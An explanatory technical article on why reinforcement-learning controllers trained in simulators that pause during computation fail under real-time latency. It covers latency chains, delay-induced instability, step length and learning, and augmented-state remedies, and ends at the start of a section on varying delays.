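# Timing assumptions learned in simulation and how they fail in real time

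## Simulated time and real time

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, such as a program that moves a robot's joints, steers a car or plays a game, by scoring its actions and adjusting it to score higher. This takes a great many attempts, and failed attempts can break real machines, so engineers usually train the controller in a simulator, a program that computes how the world would respond to each action. Simulators get many things wrong, including friction and the flex of a gearbox. Most also get time wrong, because they pause the simulated world while the controller computes its next action. When a controller trained only in such a simulator is used in real time, the world keeps changing while it computes.

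The controller is called a policy, a learned rule that turns observations into actions. An observation is what the sensors report. The state is the full condition of the robot and its surroundings, much of which the sensors don't report. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes the task as finding the policy that earns the highest score, called the reward.

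In *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot*, for example, Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018) taught a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints, to move its fingertip to random targets. The observation held the joint angles and speeds, the offset from fingertip to target, and the previous action. An action was a set of joint speeds, and the reward was the negative of the distance to the target. The policy chose a new action every 40 milliseconds. Each choice is one step, and the time between choices is the control period.

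The underlying mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) defines as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition distribution p and a reward function r. At step t, the policy π draws an action aₜ from π(a | sₜ), and the next state comes from p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

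This definition does not include real time. The index t counts decisions, and the action chosen in state sₜ always acts on state sₜ, however long the choice took. This arrangement, which Ramstedt and Pal call turn-based, suits chess. They list pausing a simulated environment during action selection among the "tricks" people have used to apply it to real-time problems.

### Two loops

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, who train language models to play the arcade games Frogger and Snake, write the two possible arrangements out as short programs. In the synchronous one, the world waits:

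1. Give the policy the current state.
2. Wait until it returns an action.
3. Apply the action, compute the next state, and start again.

The real-time one has an update interval of its own:

1. Give the policy the current state and let it start computing.
2. Let one interval pass.
3. If an action is ready, apply it. If not, apply a null action.
4. Compute the next state either way, and start again.

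A frog can reason at length at the kerb and still cross safely in the first loop, but in the second the traffic moves before it finishes reasoning.

The simulated and real-time loops differ in degree. Schneider and colleagues note that the real-time loop becomes the simulated one when the interval is long enough, so the effect of real time depends on how long the policy computes relative to how fast its world changes. A policy that takes 5 milliseconds to choose an action and must act ten times a second loses little by training in a simulation that pauses while it computes. But at the shortest interval, Schneider and colleagues' synchronously trained player lost at least 97 per cent of its reward.

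What counts as a "null action" depends on the machine. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) explain in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* that an environment that can't be paused needs a preset default behaviour for whenever the policy has no action ready. Common defaults are to stay still or to repeat the last action. The UR5 arm repeats its last action. Its software sends a command every 8 milliseconds, so it sends each 40-millisecond action five times. Repeating is fine for a slow arm, but neither default is neutral for a robot halfway through a stride.

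Riemer and colleagues also prove that a policy's shortfall against an ideal policy, one that acts well at every tick of the world, has three parts, due to inaction, delay and learning. Suppose the world advances every 10 milliseconds and the policy needs 50 to compute an action. The default behaviour then governs four ticks out of five, which causes the shortfall from inaction. The action on the fifth tick was computed for the state 50 milliseconds earlier, which causes the shortfall from delay. The shortfall from learning occurs even in a world that waits for the policy, and per second of operation it can shrink towards zero as training continues. In the worst case, the shortfall from inaction does not shrink while the policy computes one action at a time. The shortfall from delay depends on how unpredictable the world is, and disappears in a fully deterministic one, where a policy could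 in principle predict the state in which its action will take effect. A simulator that waits for the policy sets inaction and delay to zero, so training in it cannot teach a policy to reduce either.

Even the real-time loop above simplifies timing, because the game stands still between ticks. An action that arrives within the interval therefore acts on exactly the state it was computed from. A robot arm, however, keeps moving between ticks. Ramstedt and Pal's version accounts for this by delaying every action by one step. The policy computes aₜ₊₁ from sₜ while aₜ is still being carried out, so it needs both sₜ and aₜ as input, a pair known as the augmented state.

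### Speed, waiting and regularity

A simulator has at least three separate timing properties: how many simulated seconds it produces per real second, whether simulated time pauses while the policy computes an action, and whether its steps are all the same length. People who worry about simulated training often blame the first, saying that the simulation runs "too fast", but speed is not the source of the problem.

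Flight software shows that the first two are independent. PX4 is an open-source control program for drones. Its *Simulation* documentation describes a speed factor, which makes the simulated drone fly at twice real time when set to 2 and at half when set to 0.5. A powerful desktop can run the simulation at six to ten times real time. A separate setting, lockstep, makes the simulator and PX4 wait for each other. The simulator sends a sensor message, PX4 runs one round of estimation and control, and the simulator computes no physics until the motor command comes back. *PX4 Lockstep Mode*, a page from the manual for the drone simulator Project AirSim, says that a developer can therefore stop the simulator at a breakpoint and resume, and the flight controller will behave normally afterwards. This is very useful for debugging, but it also means that pauses leave no trace in the experience a policy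 learns from, whether they last a microsecond or an hour.

The driving simulator CARLA has separate settings for whether the server waits for the client and whether time steps have a fixed length. According to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, the server by default runs as fast as it can without waiting, and each step is as long as the server took to compute it. For precision, the documentation recommends a fixed step and a server that waits for a "tick" from the client. With a step of 0.05 seconds, twenty steps always make one simulated second. The documentation warns against waiting with variable steps, because the time spent waiting lengthens the next step, and the physics becomes unreliable when steps exceed 0.1 seconds. Users therefore have good reason to avoid the only waiting mode in which slow computation uses up simulated time.

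Time steps on a real robot are less even than those in simulation. Mahmood and colleagues timed the packets that the UR5 robot arm is meant to send every 8 milliseconds, and found gaps of 7.8 to 8.6 milliseconds over a cable and 0.2 to 127 milliseconds over Wi-Fi.

Speed by itself does no harm because a policy has no access to the wall clock. It learns from a sequence of observations, actions and further observations. If 50 simulated milliseconds pass between a reading and the effect of the response, that sequence comes out the same whether the computer took a second to produce it or a microsecond. The condition is that every delay in the loop runs on the simulated clock. Take a policy that needs 50 milliseconds to compute an action, both on the training computer and on the robot, and ask how much simulated time goes by between the reading and the action:

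| Simulator | At real-time speed | At ten times real time |
|---|---|---|
| World waits for the action | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| World does not wait | 50 ms | 500 ms |
| World waits, and the programmer adds a 50 ms simulated delay | 50 ms | 50 ms |

The right answer is 50. Simulator speed doesn't affect the top row, which is always wrong, or the bottom row, which is always right. It does affect the middle row, because there the computation still runs on the wall clock while the simulated world runs on its own clock.

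PX4's manual gives an example of the middle row. For simulation at ten times real time, it tells users to raise the timeout for a lost data link from 10 to 100, presumably because the ground station still sends at its ordinary pace. A person watching the screen has the same problem, since ten simulated seconds pass during one second of human reaction time. Schneider and colleagues avoid this by measuring their interval in tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. The game advances after a set number of tokens, so the speed of the hardware doesn't matter.

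### A worked example

In *MorFiC*, Mishra, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a walking policy on one simulated four-legged robot, varying its build, and then tried the policy on other robots. They report running 4,096 simulated worlds in parallel with a time step of 0.005 seconds, for a total of 400 million steps, in roughly two hours on a laptop's graphics card. That is 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, of simulated experience. Each world ran for about 97,700 steps, or about 8 minutes of simulated time.

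Those figures hold only if physics steps and policy steps are the same, and they probably are not. Simulators compute motion in short physics steps because contacts between feet and ground need fine resolution, and the policy usually acts once every several of them. The paper reports about 4,000 policy updates in training, so the 400 million steps work out to about 24 per update in each of the 4,096 worlds. It calls these steps transitions, meaning one action and its result, so they are policy steps. It does not state how many physics steps each one spans.

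Mishra and colleagues adapt code from Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021). *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* equates 25 policy steps with half a second, so each lasts 0.02 seconds, or four physics steps of 0.005 seconds. If Mishra and colleagues kept that ratio, as seems likely, their training used about 93 days of simulated experience in total, or about 33 minutes per world.

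By either estimate, the speedup comes from running 4,096 simulated worlds in parallel. Each world covered 33 minutes of simulated time in two hours or more, so it ran at about a quarter of real-time speed or less. One update, including learning, took between 2 and 2.7 seconds of real time and covered about half a second of simulated time for each robot.

In the kind of simulated training Rudin and colleagues describe, each step runs the policy, then the physics, then the reward and the next observation, so every simulated world stands still while the policy computes. Mishra and colleagues added some delay by hand, holding back actions by a random lag of up to six time steps. In explaining what went wrong on the real robots, they still name latency first, together with drift in the estimate of the robot's state.

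### The latency chain

Latency is the time from an event in the world to the effect of the action taken in response. It is the sum of several delays, and the example of somebody bumping a UR5 arm shows where each one occurs.

The arm's controller sends its joint readings once every 8 milliseconds, so nearly that long may pass before a packet reports the bump. The packet then crosses the network, and a program on the other side builds an observation from it. The policy uses an observation only once per control period, so a bump that comes just after one is used must wait almost 40 milliseconds for the next. After the policy computes a command, the command goes out at the next 8-millisecond interval and crosses the network again. The arm's controller then processes it before the motors respond. Mahmood and colleagues sent random commands and found the delay at which the motor signals best matched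 them. It was two packets (about 16 milliseconds) for the target torque and three (about 24 milliseconds) for the measured current.

Latency is the sum of the time spent on sensing, transport, waiting for the next step, computation, transport of the action, and actuation. The early terms add to the age of the observation. The last two make up the action delay, the time between choosing an action and its taking effect. In a simulator that waits for each action, computation takes no simulated time, and transport and actuation lag are also zero unless a programmer has added them.

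The order of computation also matters on a robot. A typical simulated experiment makes its learning update before choosing the next action, which doesn't delay the action in simulated time because the simulation is paused during the update. On hardware, Mahmood and colleagues recommend choosing the action first and sending it immediately, then making the learning update.

Ibarz and colleagues write that total latency usually ranges from milliseconds to seconds. They argue that it violates a basic assumption of the Markov decision process, because the next state depends on a state that arises after the sensors take their measurement. They tested two leading learning algorithms on simulated walking and grasping tasks with various latencies. Both learned efficiently at zero latency but failed when latency increased. These were failures of the training method, before any finished policy was moved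 to a robot.

### What the policy takes for granted

Many policies trained in simulation still work on real robots. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) sampled ten policies trained in simulation for a small four-legged robot, and all of them walked in the right direction on the real machine. Their ranking changed, though, and the best policy in simulation came sixth. The experiment does not separate the effects of timing from those of friction, motors or trailing cables, so we can't tell how much timing contributed to the change. Its time steps were also long, at about 0.12 seconds, which gives a small network ample time to compute.

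Nobody writes timing assumptions into a policy. They get in because training in a waiting world contains no case in which relying on them costs reward. There are four:

1. Observations are fresh. The reading describes the world as it is at the moment the policy uses it.
2. Actions take effect at once, on the state for which the policy chose them.
3. Thinking is free. A network ten times larger, or a chain of reasoning ten times longer, carries no penalty in the simulated world. The same goes for learning on the job, which Lupu and colleagues want robots to do "without pausing the environment".
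4. The overseer is always in time.

The overseer is any person or system that can correct, block or stop the agent. Ibarz and colleagues report that most robot learning up to 2020 had one human operator closely watching one robot, ready to stop it when things became unsafe. In simulation, a few lines of code do that job. Rudin and colleagues' program treats contact between a robot's body and the ground as a crash and resets the robot, and simulated time is paused during the check. A human operator has to see the fall, decide what to do and reach for the stop button while the robot keeps acting. Training with instant resets does not expose a policy to this delay.

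## What delay and step length do to a feedback loop

A controller can be the best possible one in a world that waits for it and still fail when its readings arrive one step late. A loop with a single number in it shows why. Let x be the distance from a target, for instance the error in the angle of a robot's elbow. At every step the controller reads x and subtracts a fixed fraction g of it. Engineers call g the gain. If each reading is d steps old, the error follows the rule

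x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t−d).

With d = 0 this reduces to x(t+1) = (1 − g)·x(t). Each step multiplies the error by 1 − g, so the error shrinks towards zero for any gain between 0 and 2. The best gain is 1, which removes the whole error in one step. Training that rewards fast correction in a simulator that waits for each action will push g towards 1.

Now suppose readings are one step old and somebody bumps the elbow at step 0, moving x from 0 to 1. At step 0 the controller still has the reading from before the bump, so it does nothing. At step 1 it receives the reading of 1 and subtracts 1, and the elbow reaches its target at step 2. But the reading that arrives at step 2 dates from step 1, when the error was still 1, so the controller subtracts 1 again and the elbow overshoots to −1. The same thing then happens in the other direction, and the elbow keeps swinging back and forth forever, completing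 a cycle every six steps.

| Step | No delay, g = 1 | One step late, g = 1 | Two steps late, g = 1 | One step late, g = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 0.02 |
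| 10 | 0 | −1 | 4 | 0.01 |

With readings two steps old, the same gain makes the swings grow until something breaks or hits a stop.

Trying solutions of the form x(t) = zᵗ gives the largest safe gain. They satisfy the rule when zᵈ⁺¹ − zᵈ + g = 0, and the error dies away only if every such z has magnitude below 1. For d = 1, the equation is z² − z + g = 0, whose two roots multiply to g. Above g = 1/4, the roots are complex and equal in magnitude, so each has magnitude √g and the loop is stable for g below 1. At g = 1, each step turns zᵗ through a sixth of a circle, so the error repeats every six steps.

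The same method works for a delay of any number of steps d. At the edge of stability, the loop oscillates steadily and advances by ω radians per step, so z = e^(iω) and the equation becomes e^(iω) − 1 = −g·e^(−iωd). The left side has size 2 sin(ω/2) and angle π/2 + ω/2. The right side has size g and angle π − ωd. Equating the angles gives ω = π/(2d + 1), and equating the sizes then gives a largest gain of 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)). The largest gain is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.618 with two steps and about 0.445 with three.

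A smaller gain stops the oscillation, as the last column of the table shows. For a delay of k steps, the largest gain that never overshoots is kᵏ/(k+1)ᵏ⁺¹, which is 1/4 for one step and about 0.15 for two. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) proves, given a technical condition on the gains, that a loop whose gain stays below this limit is stable even if the gain and delay change from step to step, as long as the delay never exceeds k. A low enough gain therefore also protects against jitter, the variation in latency from one step to the next.

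But caution costs reward in a world that waits. Without delay, a gain of 0.25 takes eight steps to cut the error to a tenth, against one step for a gain of 1. (A controller that also keeps track of the corrections it has already sent can do better than any fixed gain, and learning methods for delayed decision processes build on this.)

### Phase lag and delay margin

Most control theory treats time as continuous. In that setting, a delay of T seconds shifts a wave of frequency ω, in radians per second, by ωT radians, which is called the phase lag. A delay of 50 milliseconds barely shifts a slow sway but almost inverts a fast tremor. A correction that arrives half a cycle (π radians) late has the wrong sign, so it adds to the error it should cancel.

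Whether a delay makes the loop oscillate depends on how strongly the loop responds at the frequency where the total lag reaches half a cycle. A wave sent once round the loop, through the sensors, controller and machine, usually comes back larger than it started at low frequencies and smaller at high frequencies. At the crossover frequency in between, it comes back the same size. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can take at crossover before the total reaches half a cycle. Dividing the phase margin by the crossover frequency gives the delay margin, which is the extra delay the loop can take before it starts to oscillate.

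The continuous version of the elbow is x′(t) = −k·x(t−T), where k is the rate at which the controller removes an error. Its crossover frequency is k. Adding up speeds into a position introduces a lag of a quarter of a cycle, which leaves a phase margin of another quarter, or π/2 radians. The delay adds kT radians of lag at crossover, so the loop is stable only if kT is below π/2. With k = 10 per second, the limit is about 157 milliseconds. At that delay, the elbow swings once every 0.63 seconds without settling. Overshoot begins at a much shorter delay, when kT = 1/e, which here is about 37 milliseconds.

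A controller ten times as fast can tolerate only a tenth of the delay, about 16 milliseconds. The lag that Mahmood and colleagues measured between command and motor current on the UR5 arm was longer, at 24 milliseconds. With no delay, every positive k is stable, and raising k always makes the response faster. In a simulator that waits for the controller, only other limits, such as motor strength or a penalty on abrupt actions, keep training from raising k beyond the range that is stable on the real arm.

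### The limit for balancing

A low enough gain lets the elbow's controller tolerate any fixed delay, because the error stays the same when the controller does nothing. Lowering the gain doesn't achieve this for a stick balanced on end, because the stick keeps falling during the delay.

*Virtual stick balancing*, a study of human balancing, gives the standard result from control theory. *Virtual stick balancing* considers a uniform stick on a cart, with a controller that responds to the tilt φ and to the speed at which the tilt changes, both read τ seconds late:

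φ″(t) = a·φ(t) − p·φ(t−τ) − q·φ′(t−τ).

The first term is gravity, which accelerates the fall in proportion to the tilt. For a stick of length L metres, a is about 14.7/L. The gain p must exceed a, or the stick falls even without delay. Delay also sets an upper limit on p, as it did on g for the elbow. The range of workable gains shrinks as τ grows and vanishes at a critical delay.

The critical delay comes from the characteristic equation, (λ² − a)·e^(λτ) + p + qλ = 0, whose solutions λ are the growth rates of the motion. The last workable pair of gains disappears where three solutions meet at λ = 0, which requires p = a, q = aτ and 1 − aτ²/2 = 0. The critical delay is therefore √(2/a), or about 0.37·√L seconds, and no choice of p and q changes it. It is about 350 milliseconds for a 90-centimetre stick and 117 milliseconds for a 10-centimetre one.

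People balancing a stick on a fingertip have a neural delay of 0.08 to 0.22 seconds, according to estimates cited in *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart*. The formula gives a shortest manageable stick of about 36 centimetres for a delay of 0.22 seconds, and about 5 centimetres for 0.08 seconds. As the formula predicts, short sticks are harder to balance than long ones. Small legged robots have the same problem, because they fall faster than tall ones and so leave less time for computation.

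The limit applies strictly only to controllers that respond directly to old readings. A controller with a good model of the stick can predict the present tilt from the old reading and its own recent actions. In *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023) compared simulations of both kinds of control with measurements of people balancing a 90-centimetre stick. Prediction is also limited, because it cannot account for a push that happens during the delay. A falling stick's tilt grows roughly fourfold within the critical delay (by a factor of e^√2, whatever the stick's length), and the cart must then have enough room and force to catch it.

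### Holding an action

A digital controller adds delay even if it computes instantly, because it holds each action until the next step. If the control period is h seconds, the reading behind the current action ages from 0 to h seconds over the period, so it is h/2 seconds old on average. Holding therefore adds about 10 milliseconds of delay at 20-millisecond steps and about 2.5 milliseconds at 5-millisecond steps. When something bumps the robot arm between two readings, the wait until the next reading is this same delay, so a latency budget should count it only once.

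The elbow example supports the rule that a hold adds half a period of delay. The elbow's gain per step is g = kh, and a reading d steps old plus the hold gives a total delay of (d + ½)h. With this delay, the continuous limit gives a largest stable g of about 1.05 for d = 1 and 0.63 for d = 2, close to the exact values of 1 and 0.618. When the hold is the only delay, the rule overestimates the limit, giving 3.14 instead of 2. With k = 10 per second, the elbow becomes unstable at steps of 200 milliseconds even with no other delay in the loop.

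For a finished controller, then, shorter steps are better as long as the computation fits into them. A large neural network often doesn't fit, so engineers commonly split the job. *Tune to Learn* (2026) runs a learned policy on a Franka arm at 50 actions per second. Each action sets target positions for the joints, and a simple formula turns the gap between target and actual position into motor torques 1,000 times per second. The torques that keep the arm steady are therefore held for only a millisecond at a time, and the 20-millisecond hold on each action delays only changes of target.

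### Learning with short steps

Shorter steps help control but can ruin learning, even in a simulator with no latency. One cause is the discount factor γ, a number just below 1 by which reinforcement learning multiplies a reward for each step of delay before it arrives. Rewards more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away count for little, so γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps, which is 2 seconds at 20-millisecond steps but half a second at 5-millisecond steps. If a clumsy move makes a robot fall one second later, the algorithm counts 61 per cent of the fall's penalty against that move at the longer step, but only 13 per cent at the shorter one. Keeping a 2-second horizon at 5-millisecond steps requires raising γ to about 0.9975.

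*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) shows that adjusting γ is not enough for Q-learning algorithms. These algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s for one step and acting well afterwards, and pick the action with the highest Q. But an action that lasts a millisecond hardly changes that total, because the next action can undo it.

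Over a step of length δ, the reward is r(s, a)·δ, and the state moves from s to s + F(s, a)·δ, where F describes the physics. The action affects both expressions only through a term multiplied by δ. So Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, equals V(s), the value of the state itself, plus a difference proportional to δ. As δ goes to zero, Q becomes the same for every action and can't be used to rank them.

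Suppose a good action earns 10 points per second more than a bad one, in a state worth about 100 points. Their Q-values differ by 1 point at 100-millisecond steps and by 0.01 at 1-millisecond steps. A neural network that estimates values to within 0.1 will usually rank the actions correctly at 100-millisecond steps, but at 1-millisecond steps its errors can be ten times as large as the difference.

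Tallec and colleagues fix this with an idea that Leemon Baird proposed in 1994. They learn V and the rate of advantage, A = (Q − V)/δ, separately. Dividing by δ keeps A at a useful size however short the step. They also scale the learning rate with δ and explore using noise that persists from one step to the next. Policies commonly explore by replacing some actions with random ones, but they prove that at very short steps these random actions average out and the motion is no longer random.

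Tallec and colleagues compared the repaired algorithm with DDPG, a standard method of the Q-learning family, on simulated control tasks. They gave DDPG a properly scaled discount factor, so a shrinking horizon does not explain its failures. As steps shrank, DDPG's performance fell on two walking and running tasks and became erratic on a pendulum. The repaired algorithm still performed well on the pendulum and on two walking tasks. On the running task, a simulated cheetah, its performance still depended on step length. They think this may be because the cheetah can move in distinct ways, such as on its head or its back. They did not test algorithms that learn only from their current policy's experience.

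Random events also make short steps harder to learn from. Over a short step of length h, the predictable change in value is proportional to h, but the random change is proportional to √h, which is much larger when h is small. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (Cheng, Guo and Zhang, 2025) proves that when an update looks one step ahead, its variance grows as 1/h while its average stays the same. It also proves that the variance stays bounded if the update looks ahead over a fixed stretch of time instead, however many steps that takes.

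Cheng and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one-step method on a simple linear problem. The earlier method learned faster at a step of 0.001, but at 0.00001 it deteriorated while theirs, looking 100 steps ahead, did not. They also report that two standard algorithms, DDPG and SAC, worked reasonably well on simulated robots at the usual settings but degraded substantially with shorter steps and more noise.

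Theoretical guarantees have the same problem. Theorists measure learning by regret, the reward lost before reaching a good policy, and many bounds on regret grow with the number of steps. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) points out that dividing the same hour of a task into more decisions can make such a bound arbitrarily large. It looks for conditions under which value-based learning keeps its guarantees as decisions become more frequent.

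Step length also changes how a random policy behaves when it runs. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a policy that draws a random action at each step and holds it until the next step, and compares the resulting motion with the idealised, averaged motion that continuous-time theory assumes. The difference depends on the sampling frequency and vanishes only as the step length goes to zero.

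### Tuning the cycle time of real robots

On a real robot, some of the considerations above favor a short control period, or cycle time, and others favor a long one. Mahmood and colleagues tried four values on the UR5 arm. Learning was worse at 8 milliseconds than at their standard 40, better at 80, and much worse at 160. They suggest that longer steps help because repeating a command builds momentum, which a policy with short steps has to learn to do. Very long steps make control coarse and yield fewer samples per hour.

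The discount factor may also have contributed. It stayed at 0.995 throughout, which gives a horizon of 8 seconds with 40-millisecond steps but only 1.6 seconds with 8-millisecond steps, less than half of each 4-second attempt.

Mahmood and colleagues also deliberately added random delays. An average delay of 80 milliseconds in choosing actions slowed learning considerably, while an average delay of only 2 milliseconds in sending commands to the robot destroyed it. The delay-margin calculation doesn't predict so large an effect from so small a delay, but it assumes that the delay is steady and that the machine otherwise works as usual. They suggest that late commands may disturb the robot's own operation as well as the learning.

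Farrahi and Mahmood (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, asked how much of the trouble with short steps comes from settings tuned for a different step length. In a simulated reaching task, they fixed the physics at 2-millisecond steps and varied only the time between the policy's actions, from 4 to 64 milliseconds. With its usual settings, the popular algorithm PPO learned almost nothing at 4 milliseconds.

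PPO failed at short steps partly because each batch, the set of experience it uses for one update, covered less time. A batch of 2,000 samples covers 32 seconds at 16-millisecond steps but only 8 seconds at 4-millisecond steps. Enlarging the batch to cover the same time, with matching changes to other settings, prevented the failure. On a real UR5 robot arm, PPO did much worse at 10-millisecond steps than at 40-millisecond steps with the same settings. With a batch four times as large, it did as well as at 40 milliseconds or slightly better. This is good evidence that short steps don't in themselves harm learning, at least for PPO on this task.

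Adjusting the discount factor to keep the horizon constant in seconds did not always work. For PPO, the adjustment helped at long steps and hurt at short ones, so Farrahi and Mahmood recommend it only for steps longer than the one used in tuning. For SAC, the best γ depended heavily on the task. At 16-millisecond steps, it was about 0.851 for reaching, a horizon of roughly a tenth of a second, and 0.9987 for balancing a double pendulum, a horizon of about 12 seconds. The usual 0.99 gives a horizon of 1.6 seconds, which was too long for reaching and too short for balancing. Scaling a poorly chosen γ to other step lengths carries the error over to them.

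On the real arm, SAC with the usual discount factor of 0.99 did poorly at 120-millisecond steps. Scaling the value tuned at 40 milliseconds to the longer step restored almost all of the lost performance. A new task still needs one round of tuning, but not having to repeat it for every step length saves a lot of robot time, since each PPO run on the robot lasted 100 minutes and the experiments took 75 hours in all.

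### Policies that work at many step lengths

Another approach is to train one policy for a range of step lengths. The simplest method is to give the network the step length as an input. In *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control*, Nhu, Son and Lin (2025) did this for a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action so that a planner can compare options. They drew a new step length between 1 and 50 milliseconds for every training episode.

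On nine simulated manipulation tasks, the model trained on varied step lengths kept working at long steps where a model trained only at the standard 2.5 milliseconds got worse. On one task, opening a tap, it succeeded about 90 per cent of the time at 50 milliseconds. It needed no extra training data. Training on varied steps also worked better than training only on long ones. On the three tasks where Nhu and colleagues tested this, models trained only at steps of 10 milliseconds or more never succeeded, even at the steps they had trained on.

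Training on mixed step lengths can make a policy worse if the network doesn't receive the elapsed time as an input. *LaWAM* (2026) trained a robot policy on the same demonstrations sampled at 5, 10 and 20 steps per second. Success fell substantially compared with training at the original rate, and mostly recovered when the elapsed time was added as an input. This is probably because "the next action" covers 200 milliseconds of movement in one copy of the data and 50 in another, and the network could not distinguish the copies.

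Another approach is to work in continuous time and introduce steps only at the end. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) accounts for what happens between steps when computing how to improve the policy. Changing the step length when testing the trained policies had little effect on their performance.

*ODE Policy* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to output the rate at which the action should change, whereas most policies output the action itself. A standard numerical method adds up these rates from the previous action onwards to produce a continuous curve, and the engineer can choose how many points on it to send to the robot. A model trained at 20 actions per second succeeded on 94.8 per cent of simulated tasks. Without retraining, it succeeded on 93.3 per cent at 40 actions per second and 92.5 per cent at 80. These figures come from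 a single training run.

Raising the rate from 40 to 80 actions per second does not make this policy react any sooner. It plans its actions in chunks, short sequences computed from one observation, and a chunk holds 16 actions at 40 per second and 32 at 80. A chunk therefore lasts 0.4 seconds at either rate, and the camera image used to plan its last action is equally old when that action runs.

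## Delay in reinforcement-learning theory

An accurate reading that arrives late can be insufficient for choosing the right action. With a gain of 1 and readings one step late, the elbow's controller reads an error of 1 at both step 1 and step 2, but a correction is needed only after the first reading. The two cases differ only in the correction the controller sent between the readings.

Delay breaks the Markov property because what happens next depends on the actions the policy has sent since the last observation, as well as on that observation and the new action. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) treats delayed observation as a form of partial observability.

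Learning makes the problem worse. In *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025) write out the case of a one-step delay. The probability of each next state, given an old observation and a new action, contains the factor π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₂), the probability that the policy chose its previous action. Because training keeps changing the policy, the same observation and action lead to different results early and late in training, even in a deterministic environment.

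In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020) tested soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate how much reward they will bring. On the simplest of their simulated tasks, SAC's results were near random when its actions were delayed by just one step. It learned when they added the pending action to its input.

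### The augmented state

The remedy is to give the policy the actions whose effects it has not yet observed. With a total delay of d steps, and s(t) for the state at step t, the augmented state is

x(t) = (s(t−d), a(t−d), …, a(t−1)).

For the elbow, with d = 1, this is the pair (1, 0) at step 1 and (1, −1) at step 2. Adding the two numbers gives the present error, which is 1 at step 1 and 0 at step 2. A controller that subtracts this sum brings the elbow to its target at step 2 and keeps it there, with the same gain of 1 that caused endless swinging before.

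At each step, the oldest action in the queue acts on the old state, so s(t−d+1) follows the ordinary transition distribution p(· | s(t−d), a(t−d)). The queue moves up one place and the new action joins the end. Nothing else affects the next augmented state, so the process is Markov again. *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) derived such reductions for both constant and random delays. When delays are constant, only their total matters, so a reading two steps old combined with an action that takes effect three steps late poses the same problem as a reading five steps old.

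According to *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026), the reduction preserves optimality, so ordinary learning algorithms can run unchanged on the augmented state. The best policy they could find is also the best possible under the delay. It may still do worse than a policy that acts without delay, because it can't foresee a push.

Adding the queue of pending actions to the state makes the number of states grow exponentially with the delay. An Atari games console has 18 joystick actions, so with ten steps of delay, a sixth of a second at 60 frames per second, there are 18¹⁰ possible queues, or about 3.6 trillion, for every state of the game. Walsh, Nouri and colleagues (2007) proved in *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback* that no translation into an undelayed process avoids this growth in general, because with A actions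 and a delay of k steps, some problems need on the order of Aᵏ states in any equivalent undelayed process. They also proved that planning under constant delay is NP-hard, so an algorithm that is fast in every case probably doesn't exist. In their experiments, planning on the augmented state was infeasible beyond five steps of delay.

Deep learning has made it practical to include the queue of pending actions in a policy's input, because a neural network doesn't store a table entry for every possible queue. For an arm with six joint speeds, ten pending actions add only 60 numbers to the input. Learning is still harder than without delay, because the consequences of an action show up only after the policy has sent several others. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) proves that when actions take effect late, policies that depend only on the original state,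 without the queue, are sufficient as long as their rule for choosing actions may change from step to step.

### One step of delay

In the smallest case, the real-time process of Ramstedt and Pal, the policy has exactly one step to compute each action. They prove that this is equivalent to running the policy in a turn-based world whose state includes the action being carried out while the policy computes the next one. A simulator that pauses while the policy computes can therefore reproduce a one-step computing delay exactly, provided that the programmer adds a queue that holds each action for one step.

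SAC runs on this process but does worse than without the delay. Its critic learns the value of an action from the reward and state that follow, but here the new action only enters the queue, without affecting that reward or the physical state. The critic therefore needs two updates instead of one to connect an action with its effect. Ramstedt and Pal's algorithm, real-time actor-critic (RTAC), has the queue built in, since no data is needed to learn that a sent action becomes the pending one. They also merge the actor and critic into a single network.

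Ramstedt and Pal trained both algorithms eight times on each of six simulated movement tasks. RTAC learned much faster than SAC under the same delay and earned more reward. On four of the six tasks, including the two hardest, it also beat a version of SAC that had no delay. The same happened on two driving tasks with camera images. Delay is not an advantage in itself, and Ramstedt and Pal think the merged network explains the result.

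### Delays that vary

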